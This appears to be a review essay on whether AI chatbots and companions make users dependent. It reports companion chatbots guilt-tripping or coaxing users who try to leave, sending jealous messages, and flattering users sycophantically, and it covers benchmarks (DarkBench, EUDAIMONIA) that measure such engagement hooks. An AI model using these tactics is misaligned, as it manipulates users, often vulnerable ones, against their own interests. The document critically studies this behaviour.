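- soliciting care for the chatbot
- validating them excessively
- gaslighting, or making them doubt their own judgement

Baiting, coaxing and soliciting care relate most directly to users leaving, while the other patterns have more to do with long-term attachment. When one user said they had a nine o'clock curfew and didn't want to get into trouble, a companion chatbot answered that "just a few more minutes won't hurt".

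Interviews with 16 people can show that these things happen and suggest unexpected ways they might work, but they can't show how common these things are. Even if the 16 had been a random sample of users, one suicide threat among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 30%. The sample wasn't random, because Chen and Hiniker recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord and approached people who had posted about their companions. Participants then chose which excerpts to share. The conclusion that companions "are designed to hold on tightly" also goes beyond the evidence, since the researchers had access to users and their chats but not to the people who built the products.

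More than one paper seems to draw on the same interviews. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes a nearly identical study of 16 people, and Hiniker and colleagues retell several of the same stories, so these papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Hiniker and colleagues add new material, including the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. They call the patterns "ubiquitous" but publish no counts, although they could have counted them in the complete histories.

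*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined very heavy users, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely to express romantic interest, and the logs don't show how much each effect contributes.

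### Notifications and streaks

Notifications reach users after they have left, when a clinging farewell can no longer delay them. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants travelled to see her boyfriend, her AI companion sent messages to her phone asking why she was with someone else, adding, "I could be better."

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) reports that people wrote back within an hour to 96 of 428 unprompted messages from a companion chatbot (22.4%), compared with 72.6% of its ordinary replies. A gap is expected because someone who gets an ordinary reply was typing a moment ago. The 22.4% also doesn't measure the messages' effect, since some of those people would have opened the app in that hour anyway. To measure the effect, a company would have to withhold a random half of the messages and compare how many users wrote in each case.

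In the same logs, the software generated about 57,000 candidate thoughts and sent fewer than 1% of them as unprompted messages. The developer controls that filter, and with a looser one the companion would have pestered people all day.

Streaks give people a different reason to return. A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used an app and resets to zero if they miss one, so a user who takes a day off after a month loses the count they have built up. The same dislike of loss helps explain why people keep default settings. Joshi and colleagues include rewards for daily log-ins in their taxonomy, but they did not measure whether these rewards bring chatbot users back.

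### The question at the end of the answer

In general-purpose chatbots, the last line of an ordinary reply is the part mostly suspected of keeping users in the conversation. Hiniker and colleagues describe a "validate-inform-extend loop" in ChatGPT and Claude, in which the chatbot praises the request, answers it, and then asks or offers something that would prolong the exchange. For example, after giving someone a way to cook potatoes, the chatbot offers more ways. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* said that every chat ends with a series of questions and compared this to social media.

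*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known early attempt to measure such habits, has a category misleadingly called "user retention". It covers replies that try to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. The researchers wrote prompts intended to provoke six kinds of dark pattern and used language models to generate more, for a total of 660. They put each prompt once to 14 models, and three of those models judged all the replies. On average, 77% of replies to the "user retention" prompts tried to foster a sense of friendship, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

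*DarkBench* did not test whether a model resists when a user says goodbye, or whether anyone stays longer. Its percentages don't describe everyday use, because the prompts were designed to draw the behaviour out and the models ran without the system prompts that companies add to their products. The models are also long out of date. The paper is now mainly of interest because it marks when researchers began to count these behaviours.

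*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, comes closer. It defines an "engagement hook" as any tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Its 969 opening messages are ones that real people sent to ChatGPT, some of them rewritten. The researchers tested 26 models for hooks and eight other faults, such as flattery and failing to disclose that the user is talking to an AI. Grok 4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Grok 3, released 19 months before Grok 4.7, failed 67.3%, so a company can evidently change such behavior quickly.

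These totals cover all nine faults, and hooks were not among the three most common. The test also includes only checks that at least one of three older models had failed, so failures are more frequent than they would be in ordinary chats. A reply to someone's opening message can't show what happens when they try to leave. Huang and colleagues also tested some longer conversations, with two to five user messages, and found higher failure rates, partly because each check covered several replies. The benchmark doesn't cover notifications or time limits.

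OpenAI has treated at least some of these endings as a fault. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, an update on 16 March 2026 reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in one of its models. On 5 May the company announced a new default model that "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions".

A teaser is like the "one more thing" reply, but it comes before the user says goodbye. De Freitas's experiments make it likely that teasers lead users to send extra messages, although the experiments tested a companion chatbot, not ChatGPT. The case against ordinary follow-up questions is weaker, and OpenAI's use of the word "unnecessary" implies that some of them are needed.

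### Telling help from retention

A follow-up question often helps. Someone who asks how to cook potatoes may have no oven, and a chatbot should certainly ask someone who mentions chest pain when it started. People also don't always know what a chatbot can do, so an offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list may save them time. Removing every closing question would steer people too, in some cases towards leaving with an incomplete answer.

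Conversation length doesn't show whether a chatbot's question was useful, because useful and useless questions both make the conversation longer. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, records how long people spend examining an answer and how often they open the sources, and separately measures how willing they are to use the answer unchanged. Two-thirds of the answers broke one of the task's requirements, so extra time could be a good sign, since a careful reader should catch the mistake. On a companion app, the extra time might come from a user who is trying to leave and go to bed.

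A proper test of closing questions would randomly assign users to three versions of a chatbot. One would end its replies as the chatbot does now, another would stop after answering, and the third would ask a question only if the user's response could change the answer. The researchers would ask users at the start what they wanted and how long they meant to spend. They would then check whether users got what they wanted, whether they had to come back with the same problem, and whether they thought the next day that the time had been well spent.

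Suppose, using invented numbers, that people send an average of four messages to the version that stops and six to the version that always asks. If 70 in 100 people solve their problem with the first version and 85 with the second, the questions are helping. If 70 solve it with either version, the questions keep people talking without helping more of them. The third version would show whether a chatbot can reach 85 without asking everybody.

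The result could easily differ between tasks. Closing questions might help people who are planning a trip but waste the time of people who just want to convert ounces to grams. They could also lead to slightly better answers while leaving more people wishing they had stopped sooner. A company could run this test on its ordinary traffic within weeks. Outside researchers can imitate it by building their own chatbot, as De Freitas's team did with Jessie, but they can't switch off the closing question for a random half of ChatGPT's users.

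## Does warm, human-like design make users dependent?

In 2025, a team led by Hannah Rose Kirk, of the University of Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, ran two trials in which it varied how warm its own chatbot was towards about 3,500 people. These trials are the best evidence so far on whether a warm chatbot makes people dependent.

Dependence here means that someone keeps wanting or relying on a product even though it brings them little pleasure or benefit, or crowds out other sources of help. It is not a medical diagnosis. Someone who chats with a companion chatbot every evening, enjoys it and still sees their friends may be attached to it without being dependent in this sense.

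Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, use a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette they no longer enjoy. If warm chatbots worked similarly, people would enjoy them less over time but be sorrier to lose them.

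### A dial for warmth

The trials varied relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a model invites a social bond. Such a model jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, reveals more about itself as the conversation goes on and shows investment in the user.

The simplest way to make a model warm is to prompt it to be warm, but participants in an experiment could then choose their own treatment by asking the model to act differently. When simulated users made requests such as "act more like a tool", the prompted models' manner shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

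The team therefore used activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity directly. Each layer of a language model represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers generated thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, and trained a single list of numbers, *v*. Adding *v* at one layer made the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it made the cold reply more likely. If *h* stands for the normal activations at that layer, the altered model continues from

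*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dial. At +1 the model is at its warmest, at −1 it is at its coldest, and at 0 it behaves normally. The same simulated requests moved the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets anyone download, and 297 people confirmed in a preliminary study that its warmth rose steadily with λ while its replies stayed coherent.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team randomly assigned each person one of five dial settings (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1), a model with or without memory, and either personal and emotional topics or debates about British policy. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

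The main results compare the two warm settings with the two cold ones, which is a wider gap than between a warm chatbot and an ordinary one. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and put the typical 2025 model at about +0.28, already on the warm side. A company that made its current chatbot slightly warmer should expect smaller effects than these.

### More appealing, no more helpful

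Most ratings were on scales from 0 to 100. The table shows how many points higher the ratings were for warm models than for cold ones. The ratings are averaged over the month, except in the last row, where they were taken at the end of the month.

| What participants rated | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
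| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Reliance, such as wanting to consult it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Warmth changed how people felt about the model much more than how useful they found it. Its effect on reliance was small and only just statistically significant. The main evidence of wanting is the sadness measure, which the researchers call separation distress, and the average difference there was a modest six points out of 100.

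Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth setting of around +0.5, and people liked the warmest model less. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. The typical 2025 model, at +0.28, was closer to the peak than to either end of the dial.

The advantage of warm models also faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Only about half of that change came from people tiring of warmth. Over the month, ratings of warm models fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of cold models rose by 0.19. A company that compares replies in single sessions will therefore overestimate how much its customers will value warmth a month later.

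Participants' sadness about the week's conversations ending rose by about two points a week across all the groups, slightly faster with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose the model. Participants also felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was faster with warmer models. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a healthy friendship, in which the novelty wears off but the understanding deepens.

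### Saying goodbye when it costs time

Self-reports of feelings can be inaccurate, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. Those participants had reported much more separation distress than the rest (65.6 against 35.9).

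Some of these goodbyes must be good manners, since people also say goodbye to companion apps in ordinary chats. The odds of a goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% of people said goodbye after the single session. The team didn't randomly assign people between the two trials, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the month of conversation.

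The goodbye test only partly supports the idea that warmth creates attachment. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth but also fairly common with the coldest model, and the average difference between warm and cold models was not significant. After saying goodbye to the coldest model, almost 16% felt more negative about it, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings.

Kirk and colleagues then looked for people whose liking had fallen over the month while their wanting had risen, a pattern they describe as a signal of dependency formation. They found it in 23.0% of participants. There was one extra case for every 23 people who talked with a warm model instead of a cold one. That works out at roughly 25% against 21%, so most people who showed the pattern with a warm model would presumably have shown it with a cold one. Comparing warm models discussing emotions with cold models discussing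 politics gave one extra case for every 11 people, or roughly 27% against 18%.

The classification behind the 23.0% counts any fall in liking and any rise in sadness, however slight, so the figure should not be read as the share of people who became dependent. Average sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were losing a paid daily activity that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. The difference between warm and cold models is more informative, because both groups were losing that activity.

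### Memory did surprisingly little

Memory seems an obvious way to make someone dependent on a chatbot. In half of the conversations, the model received summaries of what the person had said on earlier days, including their feelings, and of any advice it had given. Participants noticed the difference. When asked whether the model seemed to remember previous conversations, they gave average ratings of 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without it.

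Yet memory made the model no more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it had no effect on participants' health. It moved people three points towards seeing the model as a friend and made AI seem 4.5 points more conscious, compared with 14.5 and 11 points for warmth. Among people whose model remembered nothing, warmth raised ratings of its memory by 13.2 points.

These results don't settle whether a default such as Claude's memory helps keep customers. After a month of ten-minute chats there was little to remember, and nobody in the trial could switch to a competitor. If memory keeps users mainly because leaving means explaining their lives again, a trial without competing products would miss the effect.

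### No gain in health, and no loss

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, general well-being and contact with other people. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Warm and cold models led to practically the same results. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health, which was not statistically significant.

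People who worry about warm chatbots can point out that the extra attachment brought no health benefit. The same interval also rules out any average harm from warmth that is more than tiny. It does not rule out serious harm to a few people, because a trial of the general population includes few people in crisis, and their results would hardly change the average.

The topic of conversation made a slight difference. After a month, the emotional health of people who discussed their emotions was 0.06 standard deviations worse than that of people who discussed politics. The emotional group fared about the same as people who had only one session, while the politics group fared somewhat better. Kirk and colleagues therefore think that people who had emotional conversations missed a benefit more than they were harmed, although the comparison with the one-session group wasn't randomised.

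The trial also couldn't show whether warm chatbots crowd out sleep, work or friends. Participants had one short session a day, at the researchers' request, and couldn't use the model for longer even if they wanted to. This ruled out overuse, which is half of what people usually mean by dependence.

### When people chose how long to talk

An earlier trial did let people decide how much to use the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, covering 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. Its nine conditions combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence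 and problematic use.

Accounts of this trial differ, partly because the paper changed. The first version, from March 2025, began its results by reporting that voice chatbots initially seemed to ease loneliness. The revised abstract reports "no significant effects" from the experimental conditions. People who cite the trial as proof that voice makes users more or less dependent are probably relying on the earlier version.

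People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent at the end of the month, whichever version they had. But the researchers assigned the voice and the topic, not the amount of use. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, and a breakup might make someone both lonelier and more likely to use one. OpenAI and MIT could have helped settle whether heavier use was the cause by giving some participants, chosen at random, a daily limit.

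The two trials' results are compatible. Fang and colleagues had only about 109 people in each of their nine conditions, so they could easily have missed a six-point difference of the kind found in the British trial. Giving a model an engaging voice is also a milder change than switching it from deliberately cold to deliberately friendly. Neither trial found that the more human-like version made people less lonely.

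### Is it the warmth or the agreement?

A warm chatbot also tends to agree with people. Kirk and colleagues tested their model for sycophancy, the habit of putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. Its score on a standard test rose steadily from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5. The trials used only the range from −1 to +1, but even there, raising λ must have increased agreement along with friendliness.

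In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effects of warmth and endorsement separately. In one experiment, 804 Americans imagined themselves in a dispute in which other people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI's reply. The reply either endorsed or criticised what they had done, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement made people more inclined to consult the AI again. The warm style had no significant effect on this or on how right they felt.

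In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic or a critical model, in a chat of eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were again about 13% more inclined to return to it than those who talked to the critical one, a difference of 0.6 on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more, by 6% to 9% depending on the measure. But they felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Whether this left them worse off depends on who had been at fault.

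The word "dependence" in the title is stronger than the evidence. After a single reply or chat, Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return for similar questions, but didn't observe whether they did. A person might say yes because the advice seemed good. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The 13% is therefore the difference between replies that supported the user and replies that expressed disapproval, and some of it may come from people avoiding disapproval.

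Part of the attachment in the British trial may still have come from the models agreeing with users rather than from jokes or simulated feelings. However, sycophantic replies in the American experiments got higher ratings for quality, while participants in the British trial rated warm models no more helpful than cold ones. If flattery had caused most of the attachment, helpfulness ratings should probably have risen too. Warmth may also need time to have an effect, since the Americans who saw different styles read only one reply.

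### People who confide in companions

Participants in these trials talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead surveyed 1,131 American adults who already used Character.AI, 237 of whom shared their chats, totaling 464,687 messages. The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

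Only 11.8% of users in the study gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, though 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe the relationship. Those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, by 0.48 on the study's scale, which is about the same as the gap between single people and everyone else. In general, heavy use went with higher well-being, but this was much less true of people who used chatbots mainly for companionship.

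In the study's most discussed finding, people who used chatbots for purposes other than companionship reported slightly higher well-being if they were more willing to disclose personal matters (+0.08 for each standard deviation of willingness). Among those who used chatbots mainly for companionship, greater willingness was associated with lower well-being (about −0.30). Stanford University (2026) calls this negative association striking because confiding in another person usually has the opposite effect.

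The reversal is uncertain, partly because it depends on about 133 people, the 11.8% who chose companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers instead counted everyone who described their chatbot in companionship terms, the difference was smaller and not significant, and they couldn't get a usable estimate from the chat logs. The direction of causation is also unclear. Of the conversations with a lot of disclosure, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress and 18.0% with suicidal thoughts. People having such thoughts are likely to report low well-being whatever they have told a chatbot.

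Zhang and colleagues say this and give both explanations. The headline of Stanford HAI's article on the study, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), includes only one of them. The survey does show that many people who turn to chatbots for company are struggling. People with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and more willing to confide in it, but the survey found no sign that this made up for the lower well-being associated with having few friends.

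### Relief from loneliness

Julian De Freitas, whose team ran the farewell experiments, also published the best-known evidence in favour of companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (*Journal of Consumer Research*), he and his colleagues found that talking with a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos. People who used the companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. *AI Companionship I*, from the Malaysian think tank Khazanah Research Institute, cites such results as a reason to think companions could help with widespread loneliness.

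Short-term relief is a real benefit, and for a person awake at 2 a.m. it may be all they wanted. The British trial found a small benefit of this kind, with people's mood 2.5 points better after talking with a warm model than after talking with a cold one, although this advantage also shrank over the month.

Relief may not add up to less loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 first-term university students. Every day for two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted with a supportive AI "friend", and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end, and chatting with the AI reduced loneliness no more than journaling did.

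The comparison with a journal makes this trial especially useful. A chatbot looks good next to doing nothing, because any daily exercise in describing one's feelings may help a little, and first-term students tend to settle in anyway. But first-term students are also surrounded by other people looking for friends. The same trial might come out differently with housebound 80-year-olds, who can't easily meet a texting partner for lunch.

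A longer study from the same laboratory followed more than 2,000 people for a year and questioned them every three months. According to 404 Media, people who used chatbots more were lonelier. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot use, and chatbot use to more loneliness. Following people over time helps establish which came first, but something else, such as losing a job, could still cause both loneliness and chatbot use.

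Studies may disagree partly because they include different users. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, argues that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it, making contented users more contented and unhappy users unhappier. If so, an average effect near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. Interviews can't establish this, but a trial as large as the British one could test it by checking whether warmth had different effects on people who started the month in poor emotional health.

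### Is it an addiction?

Some researchers think "addiction" is the right word for dependence on chatbots. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish people absorbed in role-play, people attached to a companion and people who follow question after question into "epistemic rabbit holes". The "genie" is a chatbot that gives users whatever they ask for with almost no effort on their part. The study analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 online discussion boards, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. Users described the chatbot dominating their thoughts and said they had tried and failed to quit, which are both established signs of behavioural addiction.

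In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. Their viewpoint article draws on emerging clinical observations and offers a framework for research more than a finding.

Whether users count as dependent depends partly on how researchers measure dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that researchers either adapted their questionnaires from scales for social media, smartphones or the internet, or wrote their own. Questions about craving and withdrawal may not distinguish emotional from practical dependence. A programmer who can't finish a day's work without Claude might well report discomfort when it is down, spend more time with it each month and call it essential. Someone in love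 with a Replika character might give the same answers, but the two cases have very little in common.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating* reviews research that treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of an emotional bond. That might be true of some users, but people can also feel incomplete without a useful tool, such as their glasses.

The British results don't fit a drug model well either. A larger dose of most addictive substances makes dependence more likely, but the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one. Severe addiction also means continuing despite harm, and the average participant suffered none. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement, in which heavy use takes time from healthier activities, may describe the risk better. Posts from people who have tried and failed to quit are still good evidence that some users lose control,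 but they don't show how many do or whether a colder chatbot would have prevented it.

### When the companion changes or disappears

Addiction researchers study what happens when they take a substance away from its users. Chatbot companies unintentionally create a similar situation whenever a service fails or a new model replaces an old one.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. The posts describe comfort, a place to explore identity and a chance to practise difficult conversations, but also lost friendships, trouble with schoolwork and distress when a service went down or a character's personality changed. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief, so a label reminding users that they are talking to an AI would only repeat what these teenagers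 already know.

The study can't show how common overreliance is among teenagers, because the researchers searched for words linked to attachment and overuse, and gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems. They then told a language model to pick out quotations, favouring those about dependence and difficulty stopping. A language model also estimated which writers were aged 13 to 17. It performed well in a check on 1,000 posts, but nobody verified the writers' real ages.

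The largest withdrawal so far came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older and notably warm and agreeable model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because the new model disrupted their work and others because they felt they had lost a friend or partner. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It retired the model again in February 2026, and more protests followed.

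The people who grieved for GPT-4o still had a chatbot that was at least as capable, cost the same and was available at the same hours, so they were mostly missing a particular manner of talking. That fits the British finding that warmth increases attachment without making a model seem more helpful. But people who wanted a companion may have chosen ChatGPT because of how it talked, so the episode doesn't show that GPT-4o's warmth created the attachment. Some of the anger was also about losing a model without warning, which would have annoyed even people who felt no affection for it.

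The size of the protest also doesn't show how many people were attached to GPT-4o, because those who didn't care had no reason to post. When OpenAI announced the model's final withdrawal, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure undercounts attached users, because by then GPT-4o was no longer the default, free users couldn't select it, and paying customers had to pick it from a menu.

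## Do free, always-open chatbots draw people away from human help?

People who had no emotional attachment to GPT-4o may still take their troubles to a chatbot because it is free and answers immediately. Those two features can steer people's choices even when the chatbot is curt, remembers nothing and doesn't try to prolong the conversation after they say goodbye.

### How an easy option changes a choice

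Asking a person for help takes money, time or some embarrassment, and often all three. *Engagement-Optimized Care*, the study of 18 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support, cites an average wait of 48 days for behavioural health services in the United States in 2025. One participant could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Friends are free but may be asleep when someone needs help, and several participants worried about overburdening theirs.

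A free chatbot removes these barriers for only one option. Therapists are as expensive as before and friends are as tired, so the chatbot becomes more attractive by comparison, without any deception. This is steering, though not a nudge. If the chatbot charged $5 a conversation or closed at midnight, some of its users would presumably go back to a friend or a clinic, and others would turn to nobody.

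The effect should fall mainly on people who were wavering about whether to seek human help. Someone determined to see a psychiatrist will still go, and a chatbot can't draw anyone away from a psychiatrist they could never have afforded. The dispute is largely about how many people would, without a chatbot, have just about brought themselves to ring the clinic.

Fear of judgement seems to matter about as much as the quality of support when people choose between confiding in a person and an AI. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people what they expected from telling a person or an AI about a recent emotional experience. On average, they expected a person to be more supportive but also considerably more judgemental, and both beliefs predicted their choice with similar strength. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey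 of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental-health concerns, lists fear of what might happen after telling a professional as a possible reason for using AI.

People who turn to AI for health information cite speed more often than cost. In a poll by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) of Americans who had used AI for physical or mental health information, 65% said a major reason was that they wanted a quick answer, 36% that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately, 19% that they couldn't afford to see a provider, and 18% that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

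Price looks more important in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34% of adults use chatbots for health, and that 22% of adults, or about two-thirds of those users, do so partly because chatbots are free or cheap. The two results are compatible, because most users like the low price but far fewer say a major reason is that they can't afford a doctor.

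### Who turns to a chatbot

The fastest recorded growth in turning to chatbots for emotional help is among young people. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Of those surveyed, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received professional counselling.

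Of the young people who had used a chatbot this way, 63.3% had told nobody about it, though they may have told someone about the problem itself. Adults' secrecy may matter more when they are already in treatment, because a therapist who doesn't know about the chatbot can't notice that a client has started taking problems there instead. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students who used chatbots for their mental health. Of the 42 who were in treatment or had been, 35 had not told their therapist.

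*Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice?* (Franze, Lushington and Loetscher, 2026) surveyed 500 Australian adults in July 2025 and found that 23.6% had discussed their mental health with AI. Eighty-two people who had used both AI and a professional were then asked to compare them. They strongly preferred AI on cost and ease of access, but preferred professionals on trust, accuracy and emotional support. In an ideal world, 52.4% would use both, 26.8% only a professional and 19.5% only AI.

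Other surveys give quite different totals. The lowest in the table comes from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), and the highest comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026).

| Survey | When | Who | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | US adults | Ever using a chatbot for emotional support | About 10% |
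| KFF | February–March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Mental-health information or advice from AI in the past year | 16% |
| RAND | November 2025 | 1,009 Americans aged 12–21 | Ever asking a chatbot for help with low mood, anger or stress | 19.2% |
| Franze and colleagues | July 2025 | 500 Australian adults | Ever discussing mental health with AI | 23.6% |
| Ueda and colleagues | October 2025 | 1,805 Americans aged 18–49 | Using AI for mental-health concerns in a typical week | 35.3% |

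The last figure is odd, since it counts weekly use and is still more than three times the share of adults who told Pew they had *ever* used a chatbot for emotional support. Age explains some of the gap. Young adults are the heaviest users, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), and Ueda and colleagues left out everyone over 49. They also counted personal difficulties as mental-health concerns and recruited from a commercial online survey panel. The sample doesn't represent the country, as they acknowledge, so comparisons between groups within it are more useful than the total.

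### Fewer visits, and more visits

Ueda and colleagues asked 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional whether they had been seeing one less, the same or more since they started using AI for the same purpose. Of these, 28.4% said less, 57.3% reported no change and 14.3% said more. Only the 28.4% figure appears in the abstract.

| Group | People | Less | Same | More |
|---|---|---|---|---|
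| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Seeing a professional now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

Among people in treatment, more had increased their visits than had cut them. This is only partly reassuring, because the grouping itself makes that result more likely. Anyone who quit therapy because of a chatbot would be in the "past" group, and anyone who returned to therapy after talking to one would be in the "now" group.

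People can also report fewer visits because their therapy ended as planned. Someone who saw a counsellor from January to June and started using ChatGPT in March would truthfully answer "less". Of the 145 people who reported fewer visits, 118 were no longer in treatment, and 82 scored below the survey's cut-off for moderate to severe depression or anxiety. Some of them had probably got better. Others may have lost their insurance and turned to AI because therapy had stopped, in which case AI use didn't cause the drop in visits.

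Only AI users answered the survey's question about cutting visits, so we don't know how many people who don't use AI also cut theirs over the same months. If that figure were also 28%, there would be no sign that AI had changed anything, whereas a figure of 10% would leave a large gap to explain.

The most worrying result concerns heavy users, whom Ueda and colleagues defined as people who used AI for mental health every day, or for long stretches several days a week. Half of those who had ever seen a professional were now seeing one less often. After adjustment for other characteristics, heavy users' odds of having had suicidal thoughts in the past year were about 2.4 times as high as others'. But the comparison included only 83 heavy users, and people who have just lost a therapist have an obvious reason to start using AI heavily.

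The question also didn't cover 127 AI users who had never seen a professional, the group it would be most useful to know about. A chatbot couldn't reduce their visits, but it could have kept them from making a first one or persuaded them to make it.

### Three accounts of the same figures

In KFF's poll, 42% of people who had used AI for their mental health followed up with a mental health professional. At that rate, of 100 people who take a mental-health worry to a chatbot, 42 would follow up with a professional and 58 would not. Three explanations of how the chatbot could have affected them are consistent with this result.

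One possibility is that the chatbot replaced human help, and many of the 58 would have seen a professional without it. A more favourable possibility is that most of the 58 would have had no human help anyway, so the chatbot gave them something instead of nothing. A third is that some of the 42 saw a professional because the chatbot helped them put the problem into words or decide that it was serious.

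A chatbot's net effect on how many people get human care is the number who saw a professional because of it minus the number who stayed away because of it. The splits below are invented, and in each one 42 people see a professional.

| | Mostly substitution | Evenly balanced | Mostly first steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed away because of the chatbot | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Would have had no professional help anyway | 33 | 48 | 53 |
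| Went because of the chatbot | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Would have gone anyway, and did | 37 | 32 | 22 |
| **Saw a professional, without the chatbot** | 62 | 42 | 27 |
| **Saw a professional, with the chatbot** | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| **Net change** | −20 | 0 | +15 |

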